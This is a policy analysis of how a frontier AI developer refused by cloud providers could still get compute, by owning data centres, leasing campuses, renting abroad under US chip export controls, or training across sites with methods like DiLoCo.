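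The NAACP sued xAI on 14 April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The NAACP says the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, and more than 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and called the data centre "a matter of paramount national security". Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss it on 19 October. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss, ruling that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She had not yet decided whether to order a halt while the case continues.

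The lawsuit has so far done little to slow the site's growth. The NAACP counted at least 27 turbines in April, and there were 69 by October. The site's computing capacity doubled between early April and mid-June. The ruling of 30 October came 199 days after the suit was filed, which is enough time to complete a 145-day training run of 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s. In August the company said it would replace the turbines that lack permits with a larger, permitted power plant, but this could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

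### What ownership protects against

A developer that owns its machines has no cloud provider that could close its account, freeze its only checkpoint, or give its chips to a better-paying customer. xAI, Google and Meta own most of the AI compute they use. Meta has also rented compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave since late 2025. Those firms could slow Meta's plans by refusing to serve it, but Meta could continue to train large models on its own chips.

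An owner can also rent out chips it doesn't need, as xAI's parent, SpaceX, does with Colossus 1. If another company later refused to supply SpaceX, SpaceX could take back these chips once its tenants' notice periods ended.

### A campus leased to one developer

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use whole campuses that another company provides for a single developer, an arrangement between renting and owning. According to Epoch AI, Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, had about 1,019,000 H100e in July, and Amazon's campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 818,000.

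OpenAI plans a much larger campus of this kind in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a closed uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build and own the data centre and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, according to Nvidia (2026). The first phase is planned at 4.25 gigawatts of computing power, and the campus could reach 8 gigawatts. At today's rate of about 90 megawatts per 100,000 H100e, even the first 800 megawatts, expected in 2028, would power almost 900,000 H100e.

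OpenAI could not easily get such a lease alone. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* explains that leading AI developers are growing faster than their finances and credit histories can support, and many lack the credit rating for decades-long contracts. Nvidia has therefore promised the landlord up to $105 billion if OpenAI fails to pay. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* reports that Nvidia attached the agreement to its quarterly report to regulators, with the tenant's name blacked out.

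*Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes the terms from an earlier Nvidia filing. If OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease, or otherwise misses payments, SB Energy can relet or sell the building. Nvidia then pays the difference between the proceeds and a guaranteed minimum value. Nvidia may instead take over the lease, make SB Energy look for another tenant, start a sale, or let the lease end. OpenAI must repay whatever Nvidia pays out.

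These terms protect SB Energy, the landlord, if OpenAI can't pay. They would also make it harder to remove OpenAI for any other reason, since a 20-year tenant that pays rent has a strong contractual claim to stay. The lease might allow SB Energy to suspend service on safety grounds, but the reported terms include no such right. SB Energy would probably also have less day-to-day control than a cloud provider. Nvidia writes that OpenAI will build and operate the computing equipment, which suggests SB Energy will supply mainly the building and power.

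Nvidia would have more influence over OpenAI than an ordinary guarantor. It will be the site's only chip supplier, and the plan assumes several generations of new chips over the 20 years. It has also invested $1.5 billion in the landlord. But little of the arrangement is in place yet. In August the developers had not settled the project's financing, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026), and the guarantee takes effect only as buildings enter service between 2028 and 2030.

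### What an owner still needs from others

A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider that could cut it off, but it still depends on other suppliers. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, warns investors that its data centres depend on outside companies for chips, gas, turbines, water and telecommunications. The table gives rough estimates of how a refusal by each kind of supplier would affect an owner such as SpaceX.

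| Need | Who could withhold it | When it would bite | Effect on a run under way | Effect on the next expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity or gas | Utility, gas supplier or turbine supplier | Minutes to hours | Stops or slows it | Stops it |
| Permits | Regulator or court | Months to years | Stops it only if the turbines must shut down | Delays or stops it |
| New chips | Nvidia or the factories that make its chips | At the next delivery | None | Stops it |
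| Spare parts | Nvidia and server makers | Weeks to months | Slows it gradually | Delays it |
| Software support | Nvidia | Months | Little | Delays it |
| Credit | Lenders and investors | Three to six months | Little, if the owner can pay its bills | Delays or stops it |
| Network links | Telecommunications companies | At once | Little, if the data are on site | Delays it |

Only a loss of power would stop a run as quickly as a cloud cutoff. Batteries would probably give engineers time to save a checkpoint, but they couldn't keep a run going for weeks. In April, the Southaven turbines had a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, or about 18 megawatts each. If those added later are similar, all 69 can supply about 1,260 megawatts, roughly what Colossus 2 needed in June, including cooling. An order to switch them off would therefore stop most of the site unless xAI could find other power.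 But utilities in the United States generally must serve customers who pay, so a power company that considered a model dangerous would probably need a government order to disconnect the developer.

The permit dispute also shows that stopping a developer's own cluster depends heavily on whether the authorities are willing to intervene. Mississippi's regulator accepted the turbines and the federal government defended them in court, so only a private lawsuit threatened the power supply. A regulator that wanted to stop the work could have refused permission before xAI installed anything.

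Chips are the greatest weakness in an owner's plans for growth. SpaceX has no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers and buys all its AI chips by individual purchase order, so a supplier could decline the next order. The owner could keep training new models on the chips it already has, but it would fall behind. If the capacity of the largest sites keeps doubling every seven months, an owner that matches the largest site today would have less than a third of the leader's capacity after a year without new chips. SpaceX hopes to make its own chips at a planned factory called Terafab, but it warns that the project may fail and expects to keep buying much of its hardware from others.

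Refusing to sell spare parts would work slowly. Meta's 54-day run on 16,384 chips had about 330 unplanned interruptions from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If each fault had permanently disabled one chip, Meta would have lost 2% of its chips, and a 145-day run would lose about 5%. If each fault instead took a whole server of eight chips out of use, the longer run would lose about 40%. The true loss is probably much closer to 5%, since a restart clears some faults and engineers can take working parts from broken servers. An owner that expects to be refused parts can also stock up in advance.

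If a supplier withdrew software support, installed drivers and libraries would normally keep working, though unrepaired security faults would accumulate. The loss would matter much more to an owner that was still testing a new cluster or wanted to install a newer kind of chip.

A developer that owns its cluster can lose access to credit before the machines wear out. SpaceX spent $7.7 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the first quarter of 2026, and its AI business made an operating loss of $2.5 billion. The company as a whole spent about $9 billion more on capital projects that quarter than its operations brought in, and it held $15.9 billion in cash at the end of March. At that rate, the cash would have lasted about five months without new money from investors or lenders. If the company had stopped building, most of that spending would have ended, and it could have run its existing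 clusters for much longer.

Without network links, an owner could no longer serve its model to the public. Training could continue if the training data were already on site and enough staff could work there, because a training run exchanges nearly all its data within the site. Cooling a large data centre can take a great deal of water, but Colossus 2 relies on air-cooled equipment, so a water company would have less influence there.

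### Who could build after a refusal

At Colossus 2's estimated cost of about $32,000 per H100e, a cluster of 100,000 would cost $3.2 billion. Renting that many chips for three years at $2 an hour each would cost more, at $5.3 billion, although an owner also pays for electricity and staff. A rich developer could afford to buy such a cluster, but a mid-sized firm would struggle to raise the money, particularly if investors knew that a cloud provider considered its work dangerous.

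Time is the larger obstacle for a rich developer. If it matched xAI's record at Colossus 1, it would need 122 days to build the cluster and 145 to complete the run. If it matched the first stage of Colossus 2 instead, it would need 233 days to build, but its 278,000 H100e would finish the run in about 52. Either way, the project would take about nine months, assuming the developer already had a suitable site and its chips arrived on time. Few developers could build this quickly, since waits for some large gas turbines now exceed five years. Renting would usually be faster if a host with enough chips would accept the developer.

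A new cluster would also be hard to hide. Epoch AI can get low-resolution satellite images about every three days, weather permitting, and occasional sharper ones that show land clearing, cooling equipment and turbines. A developer that moved into an old factory, as xAI did, could avoid clearing land, but its cooling equipment and turbines would still be outside. The developer's suppliers and the government would therefore probably have months to decide whether to intervene.

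Google, Meta and SpaceX are already protected from a cloud cutoff because they built their own clusters for commercial reasons, long before any cutoff. A state that controls its own land and power could also build one if it could get the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have the money to build, but they own little hardware. If they were cut off tomorrow, they would have to ask Nvidia or another chipmaker to fill a very large order soon after a cloud provider had called their work dangerous.

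## Chinese developers under chip controls

Since October 2022, the US government has required a licence to sell Nvidia's best chips to China, and Nvidia has had to turn away Chinese buyers. These controls are the longest real test of denying compute to a determined actor, as the developers affected have money, skilled engineers and a government that wants them to succeed. They are a weaker test of a cloud cutoff, because Chinese companies could still rent those chips abroad for almost all of that time.

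### Four years of changing rules

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued export controls that it said restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. BIS tightened them a year later. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS stopped judging chips by how fast they exchange data and began using performance density, or computing power relative to the chip's size. BIS also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, because chips were reaching China through other places. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says those rules aim to delay China's development of advanced AI.

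Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The government also tightened controls on the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia made for China, and Nvidia's official exports to China paused. But by April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell China the more powerful H200, according to Epoch AI.

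Mint reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, in the quarter to 25 October 2026. This was about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter (*Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, 2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the sales would amount to at most 80,000 chips. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no revenue from selling data-centre computing chips to China.

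### Chips inside China

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and their share had been falling. They had a little over 1 million H100 equivalents out of about 20 million worldwide, less than the 1.7 million OpenAI was using. The count is cumulative, so it includes Nvidia chips that Chinese firms bought legally before each new restriction. Export controls don't remove chips that have already arrived, so buyers have good reason to stockpile when they expect tighter rules.

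Most of the newer computing power in Chinese data centres comes from Huawei. Domestic chips can support serious work. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, although DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. But domestic chips are usually in much smaller clusters than those Chinese firms rent abroad, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The 2024 export controls also limit Huawei's supply of memory, which it needs for every AI chip it makes.

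Epoch AI's 5% figure excludes smuggled chips, which may have numbered more than 100,000 in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI cites reports of shipments worth several billion dollars, or at least tens of thousands of chips. American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. That would be about 250,000 chips at $30,000 each, but how many of them Chinese companies used, and where, is not publicly known. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mentions that Nvidia's B300, a restricted chip from its newer Blackwell generation, was found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

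Billing records are a poor guide to the scale of smuggling. The share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the controls began, according to a JPMorgan report cited in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. But a billing address doesn't show where the chips went, and some of the increase may come from lawful data centres in the region.

### Renting in Malaysia and Indonesia

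ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips outside China in November 2026. That was roughly as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. According to the same model, rentals made up a fifth of all the compute available to Chinese companies, and a third of what was available in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the size ChinaTalk considers large enough for frontier training.

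ChinaTalk warns that these numbers are illustrative, and earlier estimates give reason for caution. In April the newsletter had put the rented share at more than a third of the total. Its new figures imply that Chinese companies had about 4.8 million H100e besides what they rented, more than four times what Epoch AI estimated they owned eleven months earlier. Smuggled chips and a year of Huawei's production would explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

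Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, across the strait from Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at data centres linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them, and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. Between January and October 2026, compute at the Johor and Batam sites grew by the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips. That is about 70,000 a month, roughly two thirds of the rate at which OpenAI's compute grew in 2025.

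Data centre operators often don't name their tenants. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a company it describes only as a technology firm with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this company is probably ByteDance. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers, who could only have obtained the chips by renting or smuggling them. The US government has also accused Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, according to NDTV Profit.

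Two refusals in 2026 limited how much further the rentals could grow. In early November, according to ChinaTalk, Oracle backed out of a reported five-year deal to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials voiced concern. Meanwhile, BIS returned without action applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have roughly doubled Chinese firms' computing power abroad.

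Oracle's decision is the closest thing to a cloud cutoff in this history. It came before the rule on rentals existed, and it shows that informal government pressure can be enough to make a hyperscaler give up a large contract. Tencent may still find the chips elsewhere.

### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply to shipping a chip across a border. If a Malaysian company buys the chip and a Chinese company uses it over the internet, the chip never enters China. BIS had advised cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, writes that the industry had relied on this advice for nearly twenty years.

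The October 2023 rules banned the export of advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the rules did not specify whether this included chips whose computing power a Chinese firm would only rent. In May 2025 BIS warned that training AI models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military use, but it did not ban rentals in general. Chinese firms and the companies renting computing power to them therefore had reason to think that most rentals were lawful.

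The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that existing rules already require a licence when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It suggests that violators report themselves. Nvidia has reportedly told customers that it won't sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Under that limit, a site with 300,000 chips could still rent 150,000 of them to Chinese firms.

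There was also a strategic reason to allow rentals. In *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, written in early 2024, Fist argued that a government can cut off the cloud customers it worries about, but can't do the same to a buyer who already has the chips. He added that where customers could switch to foreign clouds, it might be better to keep them on American ones and so keep some knowledge of what they were doing. His article was about a rule, proposed 480 days after the first chip controls, that would have made American cloud firms identify foreign customers and report their large training runs. The rule would also have let Commerce order providers to restrict particular customers or countries, but only over malicious cyber activity, and providers would have had 180 days to comply.

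### The Remote Access Security Act and the November rule

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority to require licences for remote use of controlled chips and to punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, and the bill will lapse if the Senate does not vote on it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

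The administration acted without Congress when BIS released an interim rule on rentals in mid-November. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 758 H100s provide. This limit is strict enough for frontier training but barely affects small, specialised models. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would take about 52 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, but less than four days to train a specialised model such as AlphaFold 2.

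Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid. Linked data centres are counted together, as are Chinese subsidiaries and intermediaries acting for a Chinese firm. If a data centre can't or won't explain who its customers are, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also needed when someone else uses the chips to train or run models for Chinese companies. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports.

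For data centres that already serve Chinese companies, the rule works much like a government-ordered cloud cutoff. They must obtain a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027, or stop providing that much computing power. The notice is long enough that a tenant with about 160,000 H100e could start a run of 5 × 10^26 operations on the day the rule took effect and finish it before the deadline.

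How much of the rented compute the rule will really remove is uncertain, for several reasons:

- BIS will decide each licence application case by case and has not published the factors it will consider.
- Recommendation systems are exempt, if they only rank or suggest content and the supplier reports the arrangement. If ByteDance is DayOne's main customer, it could claim that much of the capacity there serves its video feeds, and BIS would have to verify this.
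- The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.
- A court might find that BIS exceeded its authority. WilmerHale notes that the bureau itself had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

Disagreement within the government may also weaken enforcement. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to introduce a rule it must enforce. But Commerce could still put pressure on countries that tolerate evasion through import restrictions or new licence requirements, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

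### Whether the controls worked

Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models through four years of chip restrictions. The best open models, many of them Chinese, are only a few months behind the best closed ones. If the controls were meant to keep China from building competitive AI, they failed. They may also have helped Huawei, since Chinese companies would have had less reason to put up with its immature software if they could have bought Nvidia's chips freely. The Meituan run suggests that a large Chinese developer can now train a trillion-parameter model without American chips.

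Some of the same evidence supports the opposite view. The controls left large gaps, and Chinese developers used them. If six leading Chinese models used Blackwell chips, their success is weak evidence of what their developers could have done without American hardware.

Epoch AI's 5% figure for China's share suggests that the controls have limited the scale of Chinese computing, but the low share alone doesn't prove that export rules are to blame, since American companies also spend far more on data centres. The ByteDance and Alibaba applications are better evidence. The two companies asked for about as many chips as all Chinese firms owned at the end of 2025. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $34 billion, so a lack of money was apparently not holding these firms back. They may have asked for more than they needed in the hope of getting part of it, but even a third of the request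 would have been a very large order.

Chinese developers have themselves complained of the chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, it acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less compute to train it. Both statements are also convenient excuses for a company that is behind, but DeepSeek's decision to return to Nvidia chips for R2 is consistent with them.

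The disagreement is largely about how much scale matters. A developer that follows others can learn from their published methods and train on their models' outputs, which is called distillation. It therefore needs less compute to reach a given level of capability than the first developer did. ChinaTalk accepts that the gap in capability is probably narrower than the gap in compute for this reason. Serving a model to hundreds of millions of people still takes many chips, however little compute was used to train it. The controls have probably restricted how widely Chinese companies can deploy their models, and how many experiments they can run at once, more than the quality of their best model.

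ChinaTalk has estimated how much closing the rental gap with the new rule might delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of frontier-usable compute. For every tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month. The six-month delay in the article's title corresponds to stopping roughly half of the rented compute. On the same assumption, stopping all of it would delay Chinese developers by about a year.

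These results suggest that the controls delayed Chinese developers but did not stop them. No major Chinese developer is known to have given up frontier AI because of the controls, even though the United States and its allies control the most important steps in making advanced chips. A cloud provider acting alone has much less power over a customer than these countries have over Chinese developers. However, Chinese developers had a domestic chip industry and a supportive government, and a company that an American provider refuses on safety grounds would normally have neither.

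### Could a refused Western developer rent in China?

A Western developer refused by every American cloud provider might turn to a Chinese one, which would not be bound by an agreement among American firms and might ignore a US government order. But the developer would face serious obstacles to doing a frontier-scale training run there.

Capacity is the most obvious constraint. A cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would take up about 4% of the compute inside China that is usable for frontier AI, by ChinaTalk's figures, or about a tenth of all the compute Chinese firms owned at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's. Few Chinese sites are known to come close to that size. Most of the available chips would be Huawei's, so a developer used to Nvidia would first have to port its software, which could take more than a year.

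Chinese cloud firms' Nvidia capacity in Malaysia would not solve the problem. The November rule counts computing power that a data centre provides to a Chinese company, so it would count this capacity even if a Western customer were using it.

A Chinese provider would also have to want the business. Alibaba and ByteDance have been trying to get far more chips for their own use, so renting out a large cluster would mean delaying their own models or turning away domestic customers. The provider might accept if the foreign developer paid well above the market price, or if the Chinese government wanted the developer's expertise. It might also refuse for the same reason as the American provider, if it found the evidence of danger convincing.

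An American company that trained on a large cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips would be openly taking a legal risk, though US law does not clearly forbid it. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using advanced Chinese AI chips, including Ascend, "risks violating" US export rules, because Huawei may have made the Ascend chips with American technology without permission.

Sending the model itself to China has become easier in one respect. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and BIS would normally have refused one for China, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s passes that threshold after 29 days. BIS never enforced the requirement, and the November rule removed it, according to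 National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The government could still forbid a particular transfer by other means.

The developer would also have to trust its host with the model. The host, or a Chinese government agency that asked for access, could copy the model within minutes without the developer finding out. A commercial developer whose value depends on keeping its model secret would probably rather wait for another American or European host.

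The risk of theft matters much less to a developer that plans to publish its model anyway. A mid-sized firm with an open-weight project might accept a Chinese host if it could use a few thousand chips there, and an order of that size would not strain the provider.

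## Training across many small sites over the internet

A developer that can't rent one large cluster might combine many small ones and train a single model on all of them over the internet. The largest public run of this kind used about a thousandth as much computing as a run of 5 × 10^26 operations. Linking a few professional data centres is a different method, and much more promising for a developer that a cloud provider has refused.

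### Why ordinary training needs chips close together

In ordinary training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different data. After every step they average their gradients, the corrections each group calculated for the model's parameters, and apply the same update. This keeps the copies identical, but no group can start the next step until the averages arrive. Chips update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

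Each exchange is about as large as the model, so training needs very fast links. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put their speed at hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, which is over a thousand times slower than the links between servers. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over such connections would take about 5,000 years, because each of its roughly 235,000 updates would take eight days to exchange.

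Unreliable machines also make training harder, because one machine's failure can stall all the others, and strangers' computers can disconnect permanently at any moment.

### Sending fewer and smaller updates

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method avoids most of this traffic by letting each site work alone for long periods. A round has four steps:

- every site starts from the same copy of the model and trains it for up to several hundred steps on its own data;
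- each site subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones to find its total change;
- the sites average these changes;
- a second optimiser applies the average to the starting parameters, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site continues from the result.

If M sites start from parameters θ and site m finishes at θₘ, the average change is Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ). Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *DiLoCo* that training a model across eight sites using this average worked as well as ordinary training, with 500 times less communication.

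Later versions also reduce the size of each update. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into pieces and sends them one at a time while training continues, so the link carries a steady flow instead of occasional bursts. The training run in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest changes. From each block of 4,096 numbers, it picks 64 and uses 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each block therefore takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each site stores what it left out and adds most of it to its next update. Since the sites share updates only every 30 steps, they send about 4,400 times less data than if they exchanged full gradients after every step.

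While the sites train separately, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging the copies loses some of the progress. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. The true figure could be quite different, because this extrapolates a long way from tests on a few sites.

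DiLoCo also needs a lot of memory, because every site holds the whole model and the optimiser state. At 14 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model takes up about one terabyte, or two thirds of the memory of a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. A trillion-parameter model would need about ten such servers at every site.

Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised training, gets around the memory limit by splitting the model across machines. Each machine holds only a few layers and compresses its results about a hundredfold before sending them to a machine with the next layers. This lets home graphics cards take part. Larger models suit this method better, because doubling a model's width roughly quadruples the computing in each layer but only doubles the data machines must pass on.

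### The largest public runs

The table compares four runs that trained a language model from scratch over the internet. The operation counts are estimates, equal to six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The hardware figures come from Lidin and colleagues and from Avraham and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of a 5 × 10^26 run | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
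| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1/8,300 | Up to 112 H100s from approved participants |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1/1,700 | Supplied by approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/1,050 | About 17 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1/19,000 | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

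Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo at up to 14 sites. The sites alternated between training for about 38 minutes and exchanging updates for about eight minutes, so the chips were computing 82% of the time. According to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), the model still lagged behind the best models of the time, which had trained on about ten times as much data.

Training Nous Research's Consilience took almost five times as many operations as training INTELLECT-1, but Consilience scored only 24% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. Random guessing would score about the same. In the same comparison, INTELLECT-1 scored 33% and Covenant-72B scored 67%.

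Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that training over the internet can produce a useful model. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and participants earned rewards through a blockchain network called Bittensor. At least 70 took part over the course of the run. Before combining updates, a program checked whether each one improved the model and rejected those that looked careless or copied. Covenant-72B did slightly better on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 66%, and somewhat worse on several other tests. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so Covenant-72B was almost three years behind.

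Lidin and colleagues report only 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of training, over links of at most 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are inconsistent, because each compressed update was still about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 20 of them at 500 megabits a second would take more than ten minutes. The 70 seconds would make sense if the speeds were in megabytes a second, which is eight times as fast. Connections that fast are more typical of a data centre than a home, as are servers with eight B200 GPUs.

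Pluralis-8B, trained in 2026, relied much more on ordinary people's computers, though Pluralis also ran some of its own machines. Contributors needed a connection of about 200 megabits a second. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the run maintained its speed. It processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster. It was the smallest of the four runs, using less than a tenth as many operations as Covenant-72B.

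0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, announced that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over connections of one gigabit per second. The claim is hard to check until the company retrains the model in public and then releases its weights and test results, as it has promised to do.

Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 (2025) by using reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model, which is easier than training from scratch. More than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, a program scored the attempts, and separate training machines updated the model. The machines generating attempts hardly needed to communicate with each other and could use a version of the model that was a few updates old. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralised setting, which suggests that even a company built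 around decentralised training prefers a single cluster when it can get one.

These runs also depend on central services that someone could cut off. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage at Cloudflare, which withdrew its protection from Kiwi Farms in 2022. Every new machine in the Pluralis run needed permission from a single admission program. Participants could move to another storage company, and Pluralis could restart its program elsewhere, so losing either service would probably delay the run by days rather than end it.

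### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs still used only about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If both trends continued, the gap would close around the middle of 2031.

A developer who needed only 5 × 10^26 operations would not have to wait for the gap to close. If decentralised runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B in March 2026, they would reach that size in mid-2028. But recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used about eight times as many operations as INTELLECT-1 did roughly 15 months earlier, or about fivefold growth a year. At that rate, decentralised runs would reach 5 × 10^26 operations in mid-2030. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they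 give some reason to doubt the 20-fold rate.

Epoch AI expects developers to overcome the bandwidth problem and sees the supply of chips as the main limit. It estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B could perform 9 × 10^17 operations a second, about 300 times fewer than a frontier data centre. The real speed was probably lower, since the batch sizes and round lengths in the Covenant-72B paper imply about 7 × 10^16 operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take more than 200 years.

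Epoch AI uses two older projects to estimate how much larger such networks might become. At their peak, volunteers for Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research, supplied enough computing power for about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is still 25 times too little. Bitcoin's network consists of about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but that decentralised training is unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

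A project that cloud providers had refused as dangerous would probably be nearer the low end of that range. People lent their computers to Folding@home to help find medicines, but the developer of such a project would have to pay participants, as Bitcoin does, and advertise for them while the authorities were watching.

### A few data centres instead of thousands of machines

Google's latest version of DiLoCo works between professional data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84.

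*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the sites no longer wait for each other. A central program collects a piece of the model from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. A site that fails misses some merges and catches up when it returns. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training that can carry on with fewer chips. Models of up to 9 billion parameters scored about as well as conventionally trained ones, a better result than Epoch AI's estimate of the performance penalty would suggest. The sites could also use different generations of Google's chips.

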